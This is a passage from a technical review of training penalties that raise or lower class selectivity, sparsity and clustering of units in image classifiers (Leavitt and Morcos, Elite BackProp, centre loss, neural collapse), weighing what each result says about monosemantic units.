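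Several of the controls would reveal whether the index fell only because a constant was added to the activations. The search for selective combinations subtracts each combination's minimum before scoring it, which removes any such constant. Another control, precision, is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Adding a constant doesn't change which images activate a unit most, but precision fell along with the index, so the penalty did reduce how well units single out a class.

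Leavitt and Morcos also repeated the training with a different quantity in the loss:

d′ = (m − r) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

d′ has the same numerator as the selectivity index, but its denominator uses the variances of the activations for the preferred class (σ₁²) and for the other classes (σ₂²). Adding a constant to every activation leaves d′ unchanged. As with the selectivity index, raising d′ damaged accuracy quickly, and lowering it did much less harm. But lowering d′ didn't improve ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which had gained 2 points from a lower selectivity index, even though the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.83 across that network's units. The harm from raising selectivity occurred with both measures, but the gain from lowering it seems to depend on which one the penalty uses.

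### Other explanations for the damage

A ReLU unit can die during training. If an update pushes its input below zero for every image, its gradient is zero and it never recovers. Rewarding selectivity killed many units in ResNet20, which made the network effectively smaller and could by itself explain the lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained the networks again with leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs and so always pass on some gradient. No units died, but accuracy still collapsed as α rose. In ResNet18, hardly any units had died even with ordinary ReLUs.

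A unit can also score a perfect index while responding to very few images. If it responds weakly to ten cat pictures and to no other image, its index is 1, although it misses nearly every cat. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, its precision would be only 0.11. Such units appeared at high α. At α = 0.7, however, most units in ResNet20 still responded to more than 80 per cent of images, and accuracy had already fallen by 5 points.

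Nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once during training, at every reward strength tested, so the reward did not lock them into whichever class they happened to prefer at the random start. Phasing in the reward over the first five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) reduced the damage only slightly. This suggests that poor class preferences formed early in training cause some of the harm, but most of it remains when the reward reaches full strength later.

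The effect also depended on layer depth. Penalising selectivity only in the first three layers of ResNet18 improved accuracy, while penalising it only in the last three raised accuracy by less than half a point at best, at α = −0.2, and not at all by α = −0.4. In ResNet20, a penalty on the last three layers lowered accuracy. Selective units are apparently more useful in late layers than in early ones. But even slight increases in selectivity in the late layers lowered accuracy in both networks. Leavitt and Morcos hadn't expected this so close to the output, which is selective by definition.

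### Selective units in the first epoch

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, studied the course of training to find out why networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without most of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they trained ResNet50 on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and measured selectivity in each of the network's four main modules after every epoch.

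Class selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last. More frequent checkpoints showed that the rise happened within the first 2,000 batches. The selective units in the early layers of a finished network may therefore be left over from this phase.

Deletion experiments at different epochs gave partial support. Deleting the most selective units of the early modules did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was unclear in the second module. But deleting random units did more damage at every epoch, so even early on, the selective units weren't the ones the network depended on most.

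Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective units are a crude shortcut. They found that early and late layers had very similar activations in the first epochs, and interpret this as a sign that the network was still almost linear. A nearly linear network can't build complicated features step by step. Its layers may instead all learn rough class detectors together, with the late layers relying on the early layers' detectors. They present this explanation as speculation, and the similar activations are only indirect evidence for it.

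To test whether the early rise matters, they applied the selectivity penalty at α = −20 to the first three modules, but not the last, and varied when it was on.

| When the penalty was on | Result |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onwards | Much lower accuracy, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Nearly the same accuracy as without a penalty |
| First four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, recovery by about epoch 20 |

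Penalising the network from the start lowered training accuracy as well as validation accuracy, so the network was learning less, not just generalising worse. Weaker penalties did less harm. At α = −5, networks with an early penalty did somewhat worse than those with a late one, and at α = −1 both did about as well as an ordinary network. The smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the strong penalty began at epoch 0 than when it began at epoch 5.

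Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity in the first epoch is critical to successful training. The third row of the table shows that this conclusion is too strong. Those networks trained under the same penalty during the supposedly critical epochs and still caught up once it was removed. The lasting damage came from suppressing selectivity from the start of training to the end. Perhaps a network needs a selective phase but can have it late. Or perhaps a strong penalty traps an untrained network in a poor solution that it can leave only when the penalty ends.

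The size of the penalty makes the second possibility plausible. A network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. At a mean selectivity of 0.3, roughly where the first three modules end up, α = −20 adds 6 to the loss. So at the start of training, before the network has learned anything about the images, the penalty is about as large as the task loss. Later, the network already has useful features, and lowering its selectivity may disturb them less.

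Standard training here used batches of 256 images. A random batch of that size contains only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, most of them with a single image. If the penalty used class averages from each batch, as in the 2020 experiments, it mostly compared single images. It would then have pushed units to respond alike to all images, a stricter requirement than responding alike to all classes.

### How the timing changes the earlier result

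The main claim from 2020 still holds when the penalty is moderate. ResNet18 did best at α = −1 with the penalty on from the first step, and α = −1 neither harmed nor helped ResNet50 noticeably on ImageNet. The lack of benefit there is another reason to doubt that the gain on Tiny ImageNet is general, although the two set-ups differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

ResNet18 got steadily worse below α = −3.5, possibly because a classifier needs a minimum of selectivity. But some of the drop may come from when the penalty started, since ResNet50 tolerated α = −20 almost without loss when the penalty began after the first epoch. The 2020 penalty also covered the late layers, where selectivity is more useful, and this may have contributed to the drop. No experiment has separated the effects of timing and layer choice in the same network.

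Rewarding selectivity only in the first epochs also lowered accuracy, in every version that Ranadive and colleagues tried. They thought that more selectivity at that stage might speed up learning, since the network already develops so much of it then. They tested α = 10 and 20 on the first three modules for four epochs, then α = 1 and 5 on all modules for either four epochs or one.

### Does the result extend to monosemantic units?

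These results don't show that monosemantic units are bad for a network, because Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure whether rewarding class selectivity made units more monosemantic. They used the selectivity index, precision, mutual information and d′, all of which depend on class labels. The reward may even discourage monosemantic units whose feature appears in several classes, such as a wheel detector.

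The penalty's effect on polysemanticity is just as ambiguous in the other direction. As α fell to −1, units in ResNet18 came to respond more evenly across the 200 classes. They may have turned into detectors for edges, textures and parts that many classes share, which could make them *more* monosemantic than before. Or each may have taken on several unrelated features, which would make them more polysemantic. The index would fall in both cases, so someone would have to look at the images that activate these units to find out which happened.

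The layer widths also suggest that the harm comes more from making units selective for classes than from making them selective for features. The early layers of ResNet18 have 64 units, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If each of those units responded to only one class, at least 136 classes would produce no activation in the layer, and no later layer could tell them apart. Perfect class selectivity there would therefore ruin the classifier, whereas 64 monosemantic detectors for edges and colours would be useful for all 200 classes. A shortage of units can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet20 has at least 16 units in every layer for only ten classes and suffered even more from the reward. But with one or two units per class, it would have no room for detectors of parts that several classes share either.

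Some evidence suggests that selectivity for a feature can go with better generalisation even where selectivity for a class doesn't. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Jumpei Ukita on orientation selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers edges at one angle. Networks with more orientation-selective units generalised better, and deleting those units did more damage than deleting others. This evidence has the weaknesses of correlation and deletion studies, and an edge at one angle is a much simpler feature than a wheel. Still, it shows that "selectivity" covers properties that may have opposite effects.

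The inference is strongest in the late layers, where features correspond most closely to classes. ResNet18 has 512 units in its last module, more than enough for 200 classes, and a unit there that responds only to cats may well be a monosemantic cat detector. Yet rewarding selectivity in the last three layers lowered accuracy at once. This suggests that making late units purer could hurt accuracy, but it isn't conclusive, because the reward acts on all units of a layer alike and so leaves none free to represent features that several classes share.

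More recent measurements on language models suggest a more favourable relation between selectivity and performance, although they don't involve a penalty. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares models of different sizes in the OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. It separates "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other models, from the rest, and measures how far each neuron's effect on the output is concentrated on a few words in the vocabulary. The Rosetta neurons became more selective as the models grew, while the others stayed close to zero on this measure. Larger models generally perform better, but this doesn't show that selectivity is the reason, since size changes much else as well. A neuron that promotes a few words can also still respond to several unrelated things in the input.

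The experiments that do change selectivity during training are older, from 2020 to 2023, and all use convolutional image classifiers. Leavitt and Morcos warn that their results may not carry over to more natural data and tasks, and Ranadive and colleagues say the same about language networks. Within those limits, the results count most directly against dedicating each unit to one class. Even for that aim, the mean selectivity index is a crude measure. It rises when a unit responds mainly to one class, whichever class that is, so it would be just as high if every unit in a layer responded mainly to cats. Only the task loss keeps some units available for the other 199 classes.

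## Giving each class its own small set of filters

Several methods aim to give every class its own units, which rewarding the mean selectivity index doesn't ensure. They assign each class a small group of filters, usually in the last convolutional layer, and suppress the other filters for images of that class. Their developers report little or no loss of accuracy, although Leavitt and Morcos found that even a weak reward for selectivity reduced accuracy.

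### How Elite BackProp picks its filters

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, tie each class to a few "elite" filters that fire rarely but strongly. Their method adds a penalty at one convolutional layer without changing the network's architecture.

For each training image, the algorithm averages every filter's map into one activation and adds it to a running total for that filter and that image's class. It then ranks the filters by their totals for each class, and the top K become the elite. The penalty applies to all the others:

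R = Σᵢ Σⱼ v(j, cᵢ) · Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the activation of filter j for image i, and cᵢ is the class of the image. The weight v is 0 if the filter belongs to the elite of that class. Otherwise, v is the filter's running total for the class divided by the total of the weakest elite filter. The full loss is the cross-entropy plus λR.

Suppose K is 2 and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for forest roads. The first two are the elite and have a weight of 0. The third has a weight of 60/80 = 0.75, and the fourth 0.1. So the penalty is strongest on the filter just below the elite, which widens the gap between them. Because the totals build up throughout training, a filter that falls behind early probably has little chance of joining the elite later.

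This is close to an L1 penalty with different weights for each class, and it lets one filter be in the elite of several classes. Kasioumis and colleagues want this sharing. They would rather have one tree filter than three, because trees appear in all three of their road classes.

The network could also lower the penalty just by rescaling. Halving a filter's activation and doubling the next-layer weights that multiply it halves the penalty on that filter but leaves the output unchanged. Kasioumis and colleagues therefore recommend also penalizing large weights in the next layer. They left this second penalty out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with other methods fair, and it made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

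### Sparser activations and shorter rules

The experiments used VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, with the penalty applied after the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters. One data set had 10,444 training images in three classes of road scene (forest road, highway and street). The other had 3,341 training images in six animal classes, taken from Pascal VOC, a standard photo collection.

Kasioumis and colleagues wanted sparse filters partly to make it easier to extract rules from the network. They count a filter as active if its activation is more than one standard deviation above the mean, then train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from which filters are active. Each path through the tree is a rule, for example that an image shows a highway if filters A and C are active and B is not. Fidelity is how often the tree's prediction matches the network's answer.

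| | Roads, ordinary | Roads, Elite BackProp | Animals, ordinary | Animals, Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 87.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of the rules | 79.0% | 84.5% | 57.2% | 71.5% |
| Fidelity | 82.4% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 72.7% |
| Different filters in the rules | 44 | 12 | 54 | 26 |
| Number of rules | 56 | 36 | 63 | 32 |

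Hoyer sparsity is 0 if all values are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. For 512 filters, a score of 0.56 corresponds to about 111 equally active filters, and 0.93 to about six.

The claim that Elite BackProp loses no accuracy holds against the ordinary network, which it beat by 2 to 3 points. But all four rival sparsity methods also beat the ordinary network on both data sets, and two of them reached about 92 per cent on the animal data, well above Elite BackProp. The ordinary network had no settings to tune, whereas Kasioumis and colleagues tried six values of K and four of λ for Elite BackProp and picked the best on validation data. The gain may therefore come from tuning or from regularisation in general, and not from the elite filters.

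There is better evidence that tying filters to classes shortens the rules. On the road images, a rival penalty that ignores class labels and pushes each unit's average activation towards a low level reached almost the same sparsity (0.927 against 0.929). But its rules used 19 filters instead of 12, and their fidelity was 84 per cent instead of 90. Tying filters to classes, rather than sparsity, therefore probably explains the difference.

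Kasioumis and colleagues also show two individual filters before and after the penalty. One went from firing for trees, roads and cyclists to firing only for trees, and the other went from firing for traffic signs and trees to firing only for signs. The class-based penalty does seem to have made these polysemantic units monosemantic, though two filters out of 512 are only illustrations. It may have worked because trees are most common on forest roads and signs on highways and streets. Like the selectivity index, the penalty has no obvious way to separate unrelated features that share a class.

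### Choosing the distribution in advance

In Elite BackProp, the elite emerges during training. Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2022), in *Method of Training a Deep Neural Network to Classify Data*, a patent application, also describe a version in which a person chooses it beforehand. For every class c and filter j, the user sets a probability pⱼc that the filter should be active, and the penalty for one image is

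Σⱼ (1 − pⱼc) · Aⱼ

A filter with a probability of 1 for a class can fire for that class without penalty, and a filter with a probability of 0 gets the full penalty. If two classes should share a filter, the user gives it a high probability for both. A sparse distribution gives most filters a probability near zero.

The penalty only pushes activations down, although the application describes them as converging to this distribution. A probability of 0.5 halves that push but doesn't hold the filter's activation at half strength. Whether a permitted filter fires depends on the task loss.

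In one test, Kasioumis and Inakoshi trained a network with 150 filters on the road images and gave each class its own block of 50. The average activations matched this assignment, and test accuracy was 86.6 per cent. One drawback, acknowledged in the application, is that if trees appear in two classes, each class's block may learn its own tree filter.

Another test started from a trained network and gave the 20 most active filters for each class a probability of 1 and all others 0. After further training, the average number of active filters for a forest road fell from 30.7 to 4.5. A filter again counted as active if it was more than one standard deviation above its own mean, so scaling the filters down couldn't alone have caused this drop.

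The application also covers the version with an automatic elite, but its description of the penalty conflicts with its formula. According to the text, a lower-ranked filter gets a bigger penalty, but the formula, which is the same as in *Elite BackProp*, gives the biggest penalty to the filter just outside the elite. A suggested variant that also penalises the elite would give the most active filter the biggest penalty.

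The hardest test, which also had the most classes, used photographs of 200 bird species and a layer of 1,000 filters. K was set to 20, giving each species 20 elite places, so if the network used all its filters, each would serve four species on average. Some filters came to detect heads, wings or tree branches, which appear in pictures of many species. Test accuracy was 46.8 per cent, but Kasioumis and Inakoshi give no figure for the same network without the penalty, so we can't tell how the penalty affected accuracy in this test.

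### Training filters to be on or off

Elite BackProp makes filters sparse, but their outputs are still continuous numbers, and rule extraction has to round them to 0 or 1. NeSyFOLD, a framework for extracting rules from image classifiers, does this after training and then replaces the network's final layers with the rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Elite BackProp shrinks these rules, often by more than 60 per cent, without reducing accuracy. But Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, found that extracted rules were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the network they came from, and attributed the gap to rounding after training.

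Their solution is to push the filters towards 0 or 1 during training. They first measure the size nᵢⱼ of filter j's map for image i, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. They subtract a threshold tⱼ and turn the result into a score between 0 and 1:

sᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(nᵢⱼ − tⱼ))

The threshold is 0.6 times the filter's mean size plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. Each class has K filters whose target Tᵢⱼ is 1 for images of that class, and all other filters have a target of 0. The penalty is a cross-entropy averaged over images and filters:

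S = −average of [Tᵢⱼ log sᵢⱼ + (1 − Tᵢⱼ) log(1 − sᵢⱼ)]

The total loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus 5S. With a threshold of 4, a filter of size 0 scores 0.018 and a filter of size 8 scores 0.982, so rounding the scores to 0 or 1 changes little. Unlike the penalty in Elite BackProp, this one also pushes the chosen filters toward larger sizes.

Padalkar and colleagues compared five ways of training VGG-16 with this loss. They used seven data sets: six of indoor or outdoor scenes with two to ten classes, and one of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The rule-set size in the table is the total number of filter conditions in the rules, and all figures are averages over the seven data sets.

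| Training | Network accuracy | Accuracy of the rules | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp, for comparison | 90% | 78% | 36 |
| 50 epochs without S, then 50 with S on the most active filters | 90% | 77% | 30 |
| S from the start, on the most active filters | 89% | 86% | 24 |
| S from the start, on random filters | 90% | 87% | 17 |
| Random filters, without the ordinary cross-entropy | 26% | 79% | 14 |
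| Random filters, without thresholds | 81% | 61% | 12 |

Random filters worked best, giving rules that were 9 points more accurate than those from Elite BackProp, with less than half as many conditions. On some datasets, a larger gap remained between the accuracy of the network and that of the rules. On ten kinds of room, the network was 69 per cent accurate and the rules 61 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the rules from Elite BackProp.

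The thresholds turned out to be essential. A filter's size can't be negative, so without thresholds even an inactive filter scores 0.5, and the loss can never push its score to 0.

Padalkar and colleagues attribute the late start's poor result to a bad choice of filters, since ordinary training may not reveal which ones suit the new loss. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because when the loss was applied from the start, choosing the most active filters worked almost as well as choosing random ones. The late-start networks also trained with the loss for only half as long, which may matter more.

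Without ordinary cross-entropy, the network's accuracy was at chance level, yet the rules from its filters were right 79 per cent of the time. The targets for the sparsity loss contain the class labels, so this loss is itself a form of classifier training. It turns each chosen filter into a detector for its class, and the rules only have to use the outputs of those detectors.

A filter that detects a single class can still be polysemantic. In the three-class set of bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the top bathroom filter responded to toilets and sinks, and the top kitchen filter to stoves and cabinets. Random assignment causes a bigger problem when there are many classes. With 43 signs and 20 filters for each, 860 assignments are shared among 512 filters, so about half of the filters get two or more signs. The loss then trains those filters to respond to signs that may have nothing in common,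 which makes them more polysemantic. The rules still reached 95 per cent accuracy on the signs.

The "original" network in the headline claim, which the rules come within 3 points of, was also trained with the sparsity loss. The comparison includes no network trained without a sparsity penalty, so the experiments show that the new loss reduces the accuracy lost in rule extraction, but not how it affects the network's own accuracy.

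### Two earlier designs

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) introduced a filter loss meant to make each filter detect one body part of one kind of animal. It compares a filter's map with a set of templates, one for each position where the part could be, plus a negative template for images of other classes. The loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates, so it falls when a filter fires in a single spot for its own class and stays inactive for the rest. The algorithm assigns each filter to the class that activates it most, and during the forward pass it masks activation far from the strongest point. On Pascal animals, the average score for how well a VGG-16 filter matched a labelled body part rose from 0.50 to 0.77. Accuracy fell in all 12 tests of telling one kind of animal from other images, for example from 98.7 to 95.4 per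 cent, but rose in all eight tests with several classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make later learning easier, but they didn't test this. Their modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, so the gains may not come from the filter loss.

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) added a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each pair of class and filter in the last convolutional layer. In some epochs, the network multiplies that layer's activations by the gates for the image's true class and classifies the image from the result. An L1 penalty keeps most gates near zero, though every filter must stay fully open for at least one class. In the other epochs the network trains normally, and at test time it uses no gates. On CIFAR-10, each class ended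 up with about six of the 64 filters to itself, and all classes shared about four. Deleting the filters for planes left the network unable to recognise planes, whereas an ordinary network still recognised them after losing the tenth of its filters that responded to planes most. Accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 (91.9 per cent, against 91.7 for an ordinary network), but on ImageNet it fell from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent.

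### Why the reported losses are small

All these methods act at or near the end of the network, and most of the tests have far more filters than classes.

| Experiment | Classes | Filters in the layer | Filters per class | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasioumis and colleagues, roads | 3 | 512 | 171 | +2.0 points |
| Kasioumis and colleagues, animals | 6 | 512 | 85 | +2.7 points |
| Liang and colleagues, animals | 6 | 2,048 | 341 | +0.7 points |
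| Liang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 6.4 | +0.2 points |
| Liang and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 0.5 | −1.9 points |

Spare filters look like a good explanation for the results, since the only loss in the table occurs where there are fewer filters than classes. In the best setting for Elite BackProp, K was 25, so the three road classes needed at most 75 of the 512 filters. Kasioumis and colleagues describe most filters in that layer as redundant for their tasks. But nobody varied only the number of filters, and the rows also differ in network and images.

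Two results suggest that spare filters are not the whole explanation. First, Zhang and colleagues lost accuracy in exactly the tests with two possible answers, where there were the most filters per class. Second, Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, as did Liang and colleagues, so both had the same number of filters per class in the last convolutional layer. Yet Liang and colleagues' gates did not reduce accuracy, while Leavitt and Morcos's moderate reward for selectivity reduced it by 5 points. The gates did make filters more class-specific, raising the average mutual information between a filter and its best class from 0.11 to 0.16.

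The choice of layers also differs. Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in the early layers too, which probably explains part of the gap, but accuracy also fell when they rewarded only the last three layers. A penalty on the last layer alone could still be safer. Kasioumis and colleagues left the comparison of layers to future work.

Letting classes share filters may also matter. Elite BackProp and the gates both allow several classes to use the same filter, so the network can keep a tree or wheel detector, whereas a reward for selectivity discourages such detectors. Training Elite BackProp twice with the same K, once with overlapping elites and once without, would test whether sharing matters, but none of these experiments did that.

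Elite BackProp also had an easier start, because it fine-tuned a network that already had useful features from ImageNet, using a very low learning rate, whereas Leavitt and Morcos trained from random weights. But not every method needs a pretrained network, since Liang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network from scratch.

Finally, the studies choose penalty strengths differently. Leavitt and Morcos report accuracy across the whole range of strengths, including those that ruin the network. For their main Elite BackProp results, Kasioumis and colleagues selected settings with high validation accuracy, so settings that seriously damaged the network were unlikely to be included. The selected networks were still very sparse, so the penalty clearly had an effect.

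## Pulling the activations of a class into one cluster

A penalty can act on whole activation vectors, pulling each one towards the centre of a cluster, instead of assigning filters to classes. The clusters are groups of inputs, not units. The penalty encourages similar inputs to produce similar vectors, but doesn't specify which units should be active. Such penalties have raised accuracy in several experiments, but they can't make units monosemantic on their own.

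### Clustering during training

Liao, Schwing and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Parsimonious Representations*, added a penalty based on k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means keeps K centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The penalty on one layer is

R = (1 / 2D) Σₙ ‖xₙ − μₙ‖²

where xₙ is an activation vector, μₙ is the centre nearest to it, and D is the number of activation values in the batch.

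Each training step updates the cluster centres and then the network's weights. The network computes the activations for a batch, and the algorithm assigns each activation vector to the nearest centre from the previous step. It then moves each centre towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. On CIFAR-10, the new centre was 90 per cent this average and 10 per cent the old centre. Gradient descent then updates the weights while the centres stay fixed. Activations change quickly early in training, which can leave some centres with hardly any vectors. After each epoch, the algorithm moves those centres onto vectors from the current batch, preferring vectors far from any existing centre.

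This penalty doesn't use class labels. On CIFAR-10, Liao and colleagues used 100 centres for ten classes, so one class could occupy many clusters. On CIFAR-100, they used 100 centres for 100 classes, but nothing forced the centres to match the classes.

There are three ways to split a convolutional layer's activations into vectors, shown below for a batch of 100 images and a layer of 32 filters with 8-by-8 maps.

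| Each vector stands for | Number of vectors | Length | What the penalty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image (sample) | 100 | 2,048 | Whole images |
| One position in one image | 6,400 | 32 | Local parts that several objects may share |
| One filter's map for one image (channel) | 3,200 | 64 | Patterns that recur within and across images |

### Accuracy on known and unseen categories

Liao and colleagues tested all three versions on a small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four runs. DeCov is a competing method that penalizes correlations between units.

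| Training | CIFAR-10, training set | CIFAR-10, test set | CIFAR-100, training set | CIFAR-100, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.9 | 76.3 | 68.0 | 46.2 |
| Penalty on large weights | 95.3 | 76.8 | 69.3 | 46.9 |
| Dropout | 99.1 | 77.5 | 60.8 | 48.7 |
| DeCov | 88.8 | 79.7 | 77.9 | 40.3 |
| Clustering of samples | 89.9 | 81.1 | 63.6 | 50.5 |
| Clustering of positions | 90.5 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 50.2 |
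| Clustering of channels | 89.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 49.8 |

Clustering lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy, as a good regulariser should. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two shrank from about 19 points to 9. The three versions group very different things but differed by less than a point, so the gain probably doesn't depend on finding the classes. It's unclear whether a stronger network would benefit as much, since the ordinary network of Liang and colleagues was over 10 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than any of these.

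One NIPS reviewer of *Learning Deep Parsimonious Representations* (2016) asked whether the baselines had been carefully tuned, and several asked how much the results depend on the number of centres and on the penalty strength λ. The λ values for CIFAR-100 were between 100 and 10,000 times those for CIFAR-10, depending on the layer, which suggests that λ needs to be tuned for each data set.

Liao and colleagues also fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on photographs of 200 bird species. With sample clustering, test accuracy was 61.8 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for an earlier method that trained a simple classifier on AlexNet features.

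To test the network on unseen categories, Liao and colleagues used 100 of the species for training, 50 for choosing settings and 50 for testing. Each species has a list of attributes, scored by how likely people think each one is. They trained a linear map to match AlexNet's activations to these lists, then assigned each picture of an unseen species to the species whose list matched best. Accuracy was 46.1 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for the better of two published methods and 2 per cent for guessing. However, they give no result for the same network fine-tuned without clustering, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning on birds.

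### Centre loss, the version with labels

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, gave each class one centre and used the labels to decide which vector belongs to it:

centre loss = ½ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(yᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the last hidden layer's activation vector for image i, and c(yᵢ) is the centre of its class. The centres follow the class averages from batch to batch. Wen and colleagues combine this loss with cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart and so stops the network from shrinking all the activations and centres to zero.

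Face recognition needs compact classes because the system must handle people who weren't in the training data. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, it compares their activation vectors and applies a threshold. This works only if the vectors for photographs of one person differ less than the vectors for photographs of different people.

The training set had about 700,000 images of 17,189 people, none of whom appeared in the tests. Adding centre loss raised accuracy from 97.37 to 99.28 per cent on pairs of photographs and from 91.1 to 94.9 per cent on pairs of videos. Both networks had the same architecture, so this is better evidence than the bird experiment that compact clusters can help with new classes. Accuracy on the photographs stayed fairly stable over a wide range of λ.

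### Clusters that tighten without a penalty

A tight cluster at the end of training isn't proof that a penalty created it. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of convolutional network on seven image data sets and continued training after the training error had reached roughly zero. Cross-entropy is still positive at that point because the network can always assign a higher probability to the correct class.

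During this late phase, the activation vectors of each class in the last hidden layer moved towards their class mean. Measured from their common average, the means became equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. For C classes, the cosine between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1), which corresponds to 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The output weights for each class lined up with its mean, and the network came to choose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. They used no clustering penalty, only the usual small penalty on large weights.

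The collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that, in the 2020 measurements, the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them was about 0.0001 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but above 1 on ImageNet. So a penalty can tighten the clusters only a little on easy data, but more on hard data. The tightening may also be confined to the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet18's activations for CIFAR-10 test images do not collapse.

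A fair test therefore needs a network trained for just as long without the penalty. Liao and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-100, running k-means on the fully connected layer of both networks. They measured how well the clusters matched the classes on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The score was 0.41 without the penalty and 0.49 with it. Neural collapse is unlikely to explain the difference, because both networks still got about a third of their training images wrong. On the bird photographs, where training accuracy reached 100 per cent, ordinary training might have tightened the clusters even without the penalty.

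### Why tight clusters can have mixed units

In a layer with two units, the mean activation vector could be (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for cars. We could then rotate all activation vectors by 45 degrees, as Shi and colleagues did with feature directions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for cats | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Mean for cars | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Distance between the means | 1.41 | 1.41 |
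| Distance from the cat mean of a picture that started at (1.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Selectivity index of the second unit | 1 | 0 |
| L1 sum over the two means | 2.00 | 2.83 |

The second unit now responds equally to cats and cars, but the distances between activations haven't changed, so centre loss, the k-means penalty and the silhouette coefficient are unchanged too. Cross-entropy needn't change either, because rotating the next layer's weights can compensate.

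The same problem occurs in a ReLU layer, even though it can't output −0.71. Adding 0.71 to the first unit's activation for every picture moves the means to (1.41, 0.71) and (0, 0.71). All distances stay the same, and the second unit still doesn't distinguish the classes. Papyan and colleagues' definition of neural collapse also allows any rotation of the final arrangement of class means.

Getting monosemantic units therefore requires a term that depends on the individual units. An L1 penalty would favour the arrangement before the rotation, where the L1 sum is lower, and a reward for selectivity would favour it too. But the L1 penalty left some units with two features in toy networks, and rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in image classifiers.

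A distance penalty can discourage monosemantic units. Suppose a unit detects furry legs and has an activation of 1 for the half of cat pictures that show legs, and 0 for the rest. Its mean for cats is 0.5, so it adds 0.25 to the average squared distance from the centre of the cat cluster. If its activation were 0.5 for every cat picture, it would add nothing, but it would no longer detect legs. Centre loss encourages this uniform activation because it allows only one centre per class. The k-means penalty does less harm if it has enough centres, since cats with and without visible legs can form separate clusters.

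Liao and colleagues present their clusters as interpretable, and their pictures partly support this. In the bird network, clusters of positions captured parts such as beaks and chests, while clusters of whole images captured pose and shape in lower layers and species near the top. But Liao and colleagues chose the pictures by their distance to a cluster centre, not by how strongly they activate a unit, so the centres could be interpretable even if every unit in the layer were polysemantic.

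### Attraction and repulsion between single units

Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, studied penalties that do act on single units, though in networks far smaller than any image classifier. The input and the target are each one number between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit responds most strongly at one input value, its prototype, and less the farther the input is from it. The network has as many hidden units as training examples, between 3 and 100. Alba and López-Rubio wanted the prototypes to match the training inputs, so that someone could recover the data from the weights.

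They tried three penalties, separately and in every combination:

- *coverage*, the sum over inputs of the squared distance to the nearest prototype;
- *separation*, which is high when prototypes lie close together;
- *overlap*, the sum over inputs and pairs of units of the product of the two activations.

Overlap is the closest of the three to a penalty on dispersed activation, because it penalizes the network when many units respond to one input. It also did the most damage. The averages over ten runs with 30 examples were as follows.

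| Penalty | Error in the recovered data | Prototypes outside the input range | Units that are nearest to some input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 58% | 28% |
| Coverage | 0.66 | 51% | 37% |
| Separation | 0.76 | 61% | 40% |
| Overlap | 1.08 | 100% | at most 6% |

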